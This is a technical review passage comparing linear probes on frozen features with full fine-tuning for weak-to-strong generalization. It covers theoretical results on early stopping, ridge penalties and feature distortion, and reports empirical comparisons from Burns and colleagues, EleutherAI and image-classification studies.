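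In the synthetic experiments, d_s is 100 and d_w is 200. With 1,000 weak labels, the formula puts the student's noise error at 14.5% of the supervisor's if the overlap is 10, and at 50.5% if it is 90. With unlimited labels, the shares fall to 5% and 45%. When the number of labels is 100, the same as the student's intrinsic dimension, the formula predicts the same noise error for student and supervisor. This is because it measures error on the student's training inputs, and with so few labels the student interpolates, reproducing the supervisor's answer on each of them.

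Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP image features to estimate people's ages from photographs, using five ResNet models as supervisors. PGR tended to be higher when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension, and it rose when they added noise to the training labels. The noise result supports the theory more directly than the overlap result, because CLIP and ResNet features have no common coordinates and the researchers aligned them with a random rotation. The average overlap after a random rotation depends only on the features' dimensions, not on what the two models have in common.

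The analysis also assumes that both sets of features can express the truth almost exactly, so that noise causes most of the error. When noise was low in the synthetic experiments, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. For systematic errors, such as a supervisor that always overrates long answers, the paper gives only an upper bound on the student's error, and that bound is no lower than the supervisor's systematic error.

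### How much early stopping can achieve

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) removes the advantage of better pretraining. It uses two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed, so training the top layer amounts to fitting a probe on random features. The supervisor has a limited number of units but unlimited correct labels, so its error comes only from its size. The student is infinitely wide and trains on unlimited labels from the supervisor. It can express everything the supervisor can, so at convergence it copies the supervisor exactly, and it can do better only by stopping early.

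After time t, the student's function is

f_t = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) ⟨supervisor, e_k⟩ e_k,

where the functions e_k are the principal directions of the random features and λ_k are their variances. If the truth lies in the leading directions, whatever the supervisor predicts in the others is error, and a student that stops in time learns little of it.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that in a linear network, the student's squared error can be about L_w², where L_w is the supervisor's squared error. For ReLU networks, they prove an exponent of at least 1.49, assuming the features behave like Gaussian variables. In their simulations, a student with 16,384 ReLU units had an exponent of about 1.85 at the best stopping time.

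They also prove a limit. If the truth is scaled to have an average square of 1, then at every stopping time

L_s ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L_w) − √(1 − L_w))² ≥ ¾L_w².

A supervisor with an error of 0.2 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.034. The proof does not assume random features. It assumes only that shrinking the supervisor's predictions towards zero would not bring them closer to the truth, and that shrinking the student's would not bring them closer to the weak labels. The limit may not hold when the supervisor's predictions are too large. For example, if the truth is a, the weak labels are a + 0.4c and a probe cannot express c, the probe's error is 0 although the supervisor's is 0.16. Multiplying this supervisor's predictions by 0.86 would improve them, so the limit does not apply.

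*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that ReLU networks can also reach the quadratic rate, again under a Gaussian assumption. It splits the student's error into a bias, which falls during training as the student learns the true function, and a variance, which rises as the student learns the peculiarities of its particular supervisor. The best stopping time depends on the task. A quadratic function of the inputs takes longer to learn than a linear one, by a factor of about the number of inputs. When the true function mixes simple and complicated parts, no single stopping time suits them all, and the improvement can fall short of quadratic.

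### When a penalty on the student helps

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use ridge regression for both models. The features are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the supervisor trains on n noisy labels with penalty λ_w. Its best penalty is σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance and the truth has variance 1. The outcome depends on how λ_w compares with that value:

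- If λ_w is at or above its best value, no penalty on the student makes it better than the supervisor.
- If λ_w is too small and the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty on the student gives it a lower error than the supervisor.
- If λ_w is too small but the student has more features than examples, the student needs a penalty within a limited range, and a useful range exists only if the supervisor overfitted badly enough.

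Suppose a probe has 4,096 features but only 2,000 weak labels, and its supervisor used no penalty and had twice as many training examples as features. A penalty can then help the probe only if the noise level σ² exceeds about 0.75. The paper doesn't give this threshold, but it can be calculated from the paper's error formula. With more than 4,096 weak labels, a small penalty would help at any noise level. A probe with few labels loses so much of the signal that it has to remove a lot of noise to make up for the loss.

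These results leave out the advantage of pretraining, because equal variances do not bias the student toward the truth. Moniri and Hassani add this advantage by giving the student one high-variance direction correlated with the truth. The student's error falls in proportion to the square of that correlation, and if the correlation is high enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best penalty.

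Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study how fast the student's and supervisor's errors fall as data and model size grow. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. If the supervisor is badly tuned, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even when the supervisor's own error stops falling. This does not contradict the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because that limit assumes a well-scaled supervisor, and a supervisor that has fitted noise typically predicts values that are too large.

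Much of the weak-to-strong improvement in these theorems therefore comes from correcting the supervisor's poor regularization. Tuning the supervisor on its own correct labels would remove that part of the gain and leave the part that comes from the student's better features.

### Full fine-tuning as a probe on billions of features

The same analysis covers full fine-tuning while the network stays approximately linear in its weights. For weights θ close to their starting values θ₀,

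f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The features of this linear model, called tangent features, are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which stays fixed during training. The approximation is known as the kernel or lazy regime. Dong and colleagues use it to extend their probe results to fine-tuning.

A probe's features are among the tangent features. For a network f(x) = v · g_B(x), the derivative with respect to the head v is g_B(x), which is what a probe uses. The billions of other tangent features are derivatives with respect to B. Freezing the network removes them, which changes the spectrum as well as the number of features. With 2,000 weak labels, a probe on 4,096 features and a fine-tuned model both have enough features to match every label, so the probe's smaller number of features doesn't by itself prevent it from fitting the wrong ones. With 100,000 labels, the probe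 can no longer match arbitrary labels, while the fine-tuned model still has more features than labels.

The linear approximation breaks down when the weights move far enough for the gradient to change. For example, in the one-input network f(x) = vbx with v = b = 1, raising both weights by 0.1 gives 1.21x, while the approximation gives 1.2x. Raising both by 1 gives 4x, while the approximation gives 3x. High learning rates and long training make large moves more likely.

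Moniri and Hassani cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning large pretrained models often stays in the kernel regime, but they warn that it can also leave that regime and change the features. The formulas above then no longer apply, though early stopping may still matter. According to Oliveira and Paquette, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that early stopping also improves convolutional students when data are abundant.

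### What to set besides the freeze

An experimenter who freezes the features still has to choose a penalty, a stopping rule and a number of weak labels.

The penalty λ determines how many features the probe can effectively use. A standard measure of this number is the sum of ψ/(ψ + λ) over all directions, where ψ is the variance along each direction. Computing it requires only unlabelled inputs. If the variances of 4,096 features fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a penalty of λ = 0.01 leaves the equivalent of about 370 free weights, too few to match 2,000 arbitrary labels. If a probe agrees with nearly all its training labels but with a noticeably smaller share of held-out weak labels, it is memorizing and needs a larger penalty or more examples.

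The stopping rule is harder to set, because held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Validation on them can detect when a student memorizes individual examples, but not when it learns the supervisor's rule. In the table above, the error against the weak labels keeps falling long after the error against the truth has started to rise. Finding the best stopping time or penalty requires some correct labels, or a setting carried over from similar tasks that have them. Training length also complicates comparisons between the two methods. Burns and colleagues trained their probes for far more epochs than their fine-tuned classifiers, so the two differed in more than whether the pretrained weights were frozen.

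More weak labels help the probe average out errors that its features cannot represent, but without a penalty, the probe also fits the errors that they can represent more closely. Only a penalty or early stopping can protect against this second kind of error, and only if the true labels depend on higher-variance feature directions than the errors do.

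## How full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Once fine-tuning moves the weights far enough, the student's features change, and the formulas for fixed features no longer apply. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that such changes can do harm even when every training label is correct. Fine-tuning adapts the features of inputs like those in the training set and leaves the features of other inputs largely unchanged, but the model applies the same head to both.

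Feature distortion is the best-known argument for freezing features, but it assumes correct labels and test inputs that differ from the training inputs. The standard weak-to-strong experiment has some wrong labels, and its test inputs are of the same kind as its training inputs.

### Features change only in the directions of the training inputs

Kumar and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into k features, and a head v turns the features into a prediction, f(x) = v · Bx. With squared loss on training inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the gradient for B is

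2 Σᵢ (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ.

Every term in the gradient with respect to the feature extractor B ends in a training input. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, so training never changes Bu. The head does change, and it affects the predictions for all inputs, including those along u.

An invented example in which each input is a pair of numbers shows the consequence. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the correct label is x₁ + x₂, and training starts from b = (1, 1) and v = 0. The pretrained features are perfect, since setting v to 1 gives the correct label for every input. The only training input is (1, 0), with the correct label 1.

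A linear probe holds b fixed and raises v to 1. It then predicts 1 on the unseen input (0, 1), which is right.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, v grows at a rate proportional to b₁ and b₁ at a rate proportional to v, so b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁² = 1 + v² gives v²(1 + v²) = 1, so v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. The prediction on the training input is now correct, but v is below 1 because b₁ also grew. The prediction on (0, 1) is vb₂, and b₂ is still 1, so that prediction is 0.786 instead of 1.

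Stopping earlier would not help, because the head v rises steadily from 0 to 0.786, so the prediction on (0, 1) is even lower at every earlier moment. That prediction would be right only if v reached 1, but then b₁ would be √2 and the prediction on the training input would be 1.41.

### The theorem and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result under four conditions:

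- The truth is v\* · B\*x for some ideal features B\* and ideal head v\*.
- The pretrained features B₀ are good, meaning that they differ from B\* by at most ε after the best rotation.
- The training inputs span fewer than d − k directions, while the shifted test inputs vary in every direction.
- Every combination of the pretrained features responds at least partly to directions outside the training span.

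Let L be the fine-tuned network's mean squared error on the shifted inputs. At every moment of training,

√L ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here w\* is the true function's weight vector, and σ is the smallest average square of the shifted inputs along any unit direction. The number c, which measures the fourth condition, is the smallest length that a unit vector in the span of the pretrained features can have after being projected outside the training span. Finally, φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²| measures how poorly the initial head v₀ aligns with the ideal head v\*.

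The theorem assumes features of length 1, so to apply it to the example, we start from b = (0.707, 0.707). Then c = 0.707, φ = 2, ‖w\*‖ = 1.414 and ε = 0. If the shifted inputs have σ = 1, the root-mean-square error must be at least 0.243. If the inputs vary equally and independently in both directions, the actual error at the end of training is 0.375.

The proof uses two facts about training. Features outside the training span stay fixed, so good predictions there require a head close to v\*. Gradient flow also preserves vvᵀ − BBᵀ, the general form of b₁² − v², so moving the head from a distant starting point to v\* also changes the features inside the span. That change spoils the predictions inside the span, so fine-tuning predicts poorly in at least one of the two regions.

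A probe avoids this trade-off. With ideal features and correct labels, it has no error on the shifted inputs, provided the training inputs contain enough information about each feature to determine the head. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of the probe's error to the fine-tuned network's error goes to zero.

If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, a probe usually can't fit even correct labels exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until the fit is perfect. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning does better on inputs similar to the training data, while probing does better on sufficiently different ones.

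All this depends on a poor initial head. An initial head close to v\* makes φ small, which is why Kumar and colleagues proposed starting fine-tuning from a trained probe (LP-FT). The bound also subtracts ε, so it is uninformative when the pretrained features are bad. It guarantees error in some directions outside the training span, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning errs in all of them.

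### Ten tests with shifted images

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers trained image classifiers on six correctly labeled datasets, ranging from about 20,000 to more than a million images. The pretrained networks were ResNet-50s and a vision transformer. For most datasets, the researchers tried six learning rates for fine-tuning and several penalties for the probe, then chose the settings with the highest accuracy on unshifted validation images.

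On unshifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and probing 82.9%. On shifted ones, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and probing 66.2%. The table lists the ten shifted tests, ordered by the probe's advantage.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 70.6 | 52.4 |
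| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| Living-17 animals | Other kinds of the same animals | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Entity-30 objects | Other kinds of the same objects | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 |

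The results vary widely across tests. The first three tests account for most of the seven-point gap, and over the other seven tests the probe leads by only 1.2 points on average. Fine-tuning wins on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which were built to replicate the original datasets closely. This fits the theory, which requires a large shift. DomainNet is unusual because the probe also wins on unshifted sketches, by 89.4% to 84.5%, so a large shift may not fully explain the probe's lead on the other images.

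Kumar and colleagues also tested their explanation. When they chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images, fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, but probing still led with 67.1%. Overfitting that a better stopping point would fix therefore does not explain the gap. For Living-17, they then replaced the pretrained network with MoCo-v1, an older one with worse features. Fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted animal images, 71% to 66%, as expected if probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features.

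Direct measurements of the features give weaker support. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of unshifted images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but they still moved 89% as far as the unshifted ones. In the linear model, features orthogonal to the training inputs do not move at all. Pictures of brown bears have a lot in common with pictures of black bears, so in a deep network changes learned from one affect the other. On the satellite images, fine-tuning moved the shifted features further than the unshifted ones, contrary to the prediction.

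### Wrong labels on shifted inputs

Half of the theory still holds when the training labels are wrong. The gradient formula holds for any labels, and the proof of the lower bound uses the training inputs and the initial weights but not the labels. Fine-tuning's error on the shifted inputs therefore has the same lower bound whatever the training labels are. In the rescaled example, no label on (1, 0) brings the root-mean-square error below 0.35.

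The probe's guarantee does not survive, because it assumes that the labels come from the true function. A probe with perfect features carries a label error over to new inputs. To see how the two methods compare, return to the original example with b = (1, 1) and v = 0, and change the label on (1, 0). If the label is y, the probe ends at v = y. Fine-tuning ends where v²(1 + v²) = y², so

v² = (√(1 + 4y²) − 1)/2.

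| Label on (1, 0) | Probe's prediction on (0, 1) | Fine-tuned prediction on (0, 1) | Closer to the true value, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.666 | Probe |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.786 | Probe |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.894 | Fine-tuning |

On the training input, both methods predict exactly y, so both copy the label error in full. On (0, 1), fine-tuning's prediction is always closer to zero than the probe's. Its error there is therefore larger than the probe's if the label is too low but has the right sign, and smaller if the label has the wrong sign or is too high by enough to exceed about 1.14.

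If the label is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, the probe has a lower mean squared error on (0, 1) than fine-tuning when that amount is less than about 0.275, and a higher one when it is greater.

### Wrong labels on familiar inputs

When test inputs lie within the span of the training inputs, they do not vary in directions outside it, so the factor σ is zero, which makes the lower bound zero. The standard weak-to-strong experiment is close to this case.

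Suppose the student in the example trains on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correct labels are both 1, and the supervisor gives 1.2 and 0.8. A probe can only predict the same value for both, and its best fit is 1, so it removes both errors. Fine-tuning has enough freedom to copy the supervisor, and it adjusts b₁ and b₂ separately until it predicts 1.2 and 0.8. This isn't feature distortion in Kumar and colleagues' sense, because the training inputs cover every direction.

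In the theory, that freedom also gives fine-tuning its advantage on unshifted inputs, so its 2.2-point lead on unshifted images in 2022, with correct labels, is poor evidence about weak labels. However, if the true values in the example had been 1.2 and 0.8, fine-tuning would have been right on both inputs and the probe wrong.

Distortion could still matter for weak-to-strong training in at least two cases. The first is when the training set is small, because a few examples may not span even the space of inputs they are drawn from. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which probing could beat fine-tuning on unshifted images when there were very few examples. With more than 30 examples per class, fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets. The second case is when the supervisor labels only the questions it can judge, such as easy ones, and the student must then answer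 harder ones. The test inputs would then differ from the training inputs, and some of the training labels would be wrong.

The initial head matters in both cases. Burns and colleagues initialised theirs with the unembedding weights. If those weights already favour the correct answers, φ is smaller than for a random head, and the theory predicts less distortion.

### Learning rate and feature drift

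The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, so it doesn't account for the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with 1 billion weights each on a dialogue dataset, using a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

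Representation drift followed the same pattern. The researchers measured drift as the average angle between the main directions of variation in a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. At any given training loss, higher learning rates rotated the features further.

Their explanation is that larger steps rotate the features more for each unit of loss reduction. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss, because the loss is curved. Suppose, for illustration, that a step of size α rotates the features by α units and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. The rotation per unit of loss reduction is then about 1.05 units for a step of 0.1 and 2 units for a step of 1. Most of the difference in rotation between learning rates appears in the first part of training.

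The curvature depends on pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues link this to sharper curvature in the finished model and more forgetting during fine-tuning. They suggest this explains a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that a model pretrained for longer can end up worse after fine-tuning than an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

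These experiments measured the loss of other abilities, while Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on the same task with different inputs. They also used ordinary dialogues as training data, with no weak supervisor. Still, the finding complicates any comparison between a probe and "full fine-tuning", because two students can fit the weak labels equally well even if their features have changed by quite different amounts. A result at one learning rate may therefore not hold at another.

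### Moving the head faster than the features

In the two-number example, b₁ grows because it learns at the same speed as the head. If the head learned much faster, it would reach 1 before b₁ had changed much. Kumar and colleagues tested this idea on Living-17 by giving the head ten times the learning rate of the other layers. Accuracy on the shifted animals rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, still below the probe's 82.2%.

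Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the limit in which the head learns infinitely faster than the hidden layer. The network already has m of the m + 1 features that generate the labels, and one unused unit with very small weights. A unit changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length, so a unit of length 0.1 turns 100 times as fast as a unit of length 1 with the same gradient. As its length goes to zero, the unused unit can learn the missing feature while the pretrained features stay fixed.

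They prove that this works with a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, regardless of how many features the network already has. The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal and that d is large compared with m². In their simulation, with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning and LP-FT both distorted the pretrained features substantially. Fine-tuning with a fast head barely distorted them and had a much lower test error. A probe kept the features intact by construction but could not learn the missing one.

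The labels in this work are correct, but the theorem also applies when they contain a weak supervisor's systematic error. If the truth consists of the m pretrained features alone and the extra term in the labels is the error, the mathematics is the same, and the network learns the error perfectly while preserving every pretrained feature. Preventing feature distortion therefore does not by itself prevent a student from copying its supervisor's errors.

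### The pretrained representation

How much harm fine-tuning does also depends on the features it starts from. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two methods on models of electrical recordings from the brain. Fine-tuning did worse than a probe on frozen features in 28 of 109 conditions, and the results varied widely by model. With EEGPT, fine-tuning did worse in 19 of 24 conditions, and averaged 5.1 points lower across all 24. With CBraMod, it did better in 19 of 25, by an average of 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion.

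In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) isolate the effect of the representation by pretraining 278 small transformers that differ only in their random seed. The models learn geometric relations between cities, and their final pretraining losses all lie within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tune each model to compute the angle between two line segments whose endpoints are cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example are either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test examples mix the two groups.

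Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models still did well on new questions like those they were trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, so accuracy on those questions did not show which models had learned something general. Models that generalized better tended to have changed their weights less (a correlation of −0.40).

Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the features, to test whether the other models had fitted the task by reshaping theirs. Models that started with suitable features could still learn the task. The rest did poorly even on the kind of question they were trained on. Accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 across the 278 models.

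Yang and Park used correct labels too. Their results suggest treating it as a warning sign when a student fits weak labels well under full fine-tuning but poorly when its features can hardly change. The fit then depends on reshaping the features, but this test can't show whether the reshaping helped the student learn the correct answers or the supervisor's errors.

### What studies with wrong labels have measured

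*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three language models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a random share of the training labels flipped. GPT-2, the only one with all its weights trained, scored 91.3% with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% flipped, 88.8% with 30% and 75.5% with 40%. Fine-tuning can therefore withstand a good deal of random label error before accuracy falls sharply.

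The study also finds that, compared with fine-tuning on clean labels, fine-tuning on noisy labels changes the representations mainly in the layers that carry the most information about the task, while attention patterns stay comparatively stable. Because both models are fine-tuned, this comparison shows how much wrong labels change the result, but not how far either model has moved from its pretrained features, which is what feature distortion means.

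Random flips are also a mild test, because a supervisor's errors tend to be systematic. The study also doesn't train a student as a probe on the original pretrained features. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) trains probes on image features with random label errors, but the features are frozen, so the wrong labels cannot distort them. To measure how a weak supervisor's errors affect distortion, a study would need to compare students fine-tuned on weak labels with students fine-tuned on correct ones, and measure each against its pretrained features and against a probe trained on the same labels.

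## Measured accuracy of probes and fine-tuned students

In experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), full fine-tuning beat a linear probe by about ten percentage points on language tasks with correct labels. They also report better results for fine-tuning with labels from a weak supervisor, but they give fewer numbers for that case. Most other probe experiments also change something else, such as the supervisor, the layer or the kind of fine-tuning.

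### The 2023 comparison on language tasks

Burns and colleagues trained students from the GPT-4 family on a subset of their yes-or-no language tasks, using both linear probing and full fine-tuning, each with weak labels and with correct ones. The probes used the activations just before the unembedding. With correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuning 82%. Guessing scores 50% on these tasks, so the probe scored 22 points above chance and fine-tuning 32. The researchers conclude that for most of the tasks, the final activations do not represent the best solution in a completely linear form.

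The paper plots the two weak-label averages without printing their values, but its text implies upper limits. Each method did worse with weak labels than with correct ones, so the weak-label probe scored below 72%. Another student, fine-tuned on weak labels and then probed with correct ones, reached 78% and noticeably beat the student that was only fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on weak labels therefore scored below 78%, more than four points lower than with correct labels.

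Freezing the features lowers a probe's accuracy by ten points, so the probe can beat a fine-tuned student only if the supervisor's errors lower its accuracy by at least ten points less than they lower the student's. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows when this is possible. In the main language experiments, fine-tuned students recovered more than 20% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. If a student recovers half the gap and the ceiling is 82%, a supervisor with 70% accuracy produces a fine-tuned student with 76%. A probe that copied none of the supervisor's errors would reach only 72%, so it could beat the student only if the supervisor's accuracy were below 62%. If the student recovers only a quarter of the gap, which is about what the largest student recovered with the smallest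 supervisor, this threshold rises to about 69%.

On an average task of this kind, freezing the strong model would therefore beat fine-tuning only if the supervisor were poor and the probe ignored most of the supervisor's errors. On a task where the probe's ceiling is only two points below that of fine-tuning, the probe would match fine-tuning by losing two fewer points to those errors.

The description of the comparison doesn't name the tasks, the size of the student or the model that supplied the weak labels. The comparison covers only linear classifiers on the last layer, so the ten-point deficit reflects a limit on what a linear probe can extract from that layer, and the frozen network may be able to do more.

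Burns and colleagues also tested prompting on seven language tasks, putting five labelled examples in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. With correct labels, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models. With weak labels, it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning for the largest students but did poorly for smaller ones. Unlike a probe, the examples in a prompt change the activations that the network computes for the test question. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from tasks that resemble the pretraining text, so its advantage may not carry over to problems beyond human ability.

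### When the supervisor is a probe too

In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues froze the supervisor as well as the student. They fitted a linear head to the small model with correct labels, then used that head's predictions as weak labels to fit another linear head to the large model. They trained both heads for 200 epochs using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 128 and no weight decay. They stopped training the student when its predictions best matched held-out weak labels.

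The results were broadly similar to those of full fine-tuning. Students beat their supervisors, and the curves for different model sizes looked similar, though fine-tuning gave higher accuracy. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur without changing the student's features. But the comparison doesn't isolate how much accuracy the student loses by being frozen, because the supervisor was also a probe instead of a fine-tuned model. A probe on a small model makes different mistakes than the same model does after fine-tuning, and, as Xue and colleagues' formula shows, the mistakes that a frozen student picks up depend on the features of both models.

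The probes also had no penalty on their weights, so early stopping was their only protection against fitting the wrong labels. A tuned penalty might have raised their accuracy, particularly on small datasets.

The methods Burns and colleagues tested on probes transferred unevenly to fine-tuning, so a probing result is a reason to run the fine-tuning experiment but can't replace it. Their confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, first showed gains in the probing experiments. With fine-tuning, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a somewhat larger one, also helped in the probing experiments. With fine-tuning, it helped on chess puzzles but brought only small improvements on language tasks. Two simpler penalties on uncertain predictions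 looked useful for probes but generally did worse than the confidence loss in fine-tuning.

### Image probes trained on AlexNet's labels

Burns and colleagues report exact weak-label results for image probes. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. This pretraining rules out one alternative explanation of the language results, that the student had already seen the answers.

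AlexNet labelled the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The researchers trained linear probes on 40,000 of them and tested on the other 10,000.

| Frozen student | Supervisor (%) | Probe on weak labels (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points. Frozen features let these students avoid some of AlexNet's errors. But the experiment did not include a student fine-tuned on the same labels, so it can't show whether updating the features would have led to more copying or to higher accuracy. The ResNet-50 probe also trained for 20 epochs and the ViT-B/8 probe for only 5. Early stopping can itself limit copying, so the difference between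 the two students may not come from their features alone.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same pair of models, AlexNet and the DINO ResNet-50, to examine how PGR changes when the images differ from those the supervisor was trained on.

Probes did less well in an experiment on images. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used a vision model to supervise CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text descriptions. The images came from DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six visual styles, from photographs to quick drawings. Linear probes often overfitted to the supervisor and reached a test accuracy close to the supervisor's. Prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors placed before the category name in the text, often did the same.

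Li and colleagues propose an alternative that also keeps the image features frozen. It trains one vector per category, called a prototype, and assigns each image to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. Each prototype starts as CLIP's text embedding of the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the category name. The method beat strong baselines by 3.67%.

An ordinary linear probe can express every decision the prototypes can. An image's feature vector has the same length whichever category it is compared with, so ranking the categories by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by a linear score with prototypes scaled to length 1. The two methods differ in their starting point and in how the scores are scaled during training. A head that starts from CLIP's text embeddings already contains some of CLIP's information about the categories, which training on weak labels adjusts.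 This supports the earlier theoretical point that freezing the features doesn't by itself keep a student from copying its supervisor, because the outcome also depends on how the head is trained.

### Open models and a partly fine-tuned student

EleutherAI compared probes with fine-tuned students on 21 language datasets, using labels from the same supervisor for both. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned student trained for three epochs using rank-8 LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00008 and a batch size of 32.

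The team trained two kinds of probe on the activations at layer 16, leaving the network frozen in both cases. The first was a linear probe, logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 on the squared weights. The second was a nonlinear nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and combines their weak labels. This removes scattered errors well. If each neighbour independently had a 30% chance of a wrong label, a majority of 50 would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But it can't remove errors that all the neighbours share, as when the supervisor always gets a certain type of question wrong.

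Both probes did poorly on many datasets compared with the LoRA student, although they occasionally beat it. EleutherAI shows these results in charts without printed values, and the chart of probe predictions leaves out some extremely low PGR scores. PGR can fall this low when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. For example, if the supervisor scores 0.95, the ceiling 0.97 and the probe 0.85, PGR is −0.10/0.02, or −500%.

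EleutherAI computes these PGR scores from ROC AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. It doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a badly placed cut-off lowers a probe's accuracy but not its AUC. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the 72% and 82% that Burns and colleagues report.

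LoRA is also a restricted form of fine-tuning. Based on Llama 3's published dimensions, rank-8 additions to every weight matrix in its layers would have about 21 million trainable weights. That is around 5,000 times as many as the 4,096 in a two-class probe, but only about 0.3% of what full fine-tuning changes. The comparison shows that letting the features change a little was usually better than keeping them fixed, but it doesn't show what happens when every weight can change. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) follows EleutherAI's set-up for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, so there is the same reason not to treat its students as fully fine-tuned.

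The loss function also differed, since EleutherAI's LoRA students trained by default with an added confidence term. The loss with this term did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), so it probably explains little of the probes' lower accuracy.

EleutherAI also tried using probes to clean the weak labels before fine-tuning. In one version, it removed the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the supervisor. In another, it replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trained the LoRA student on those. Neither consistently improved on ordinary training. Relabelling may achieve little, for a reason EleutherAI does not give, because the probe relabels the same examples it was trained on. If it has memorized their weak labels, it reproduces most of the errors.

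### Easy questions with correct labels

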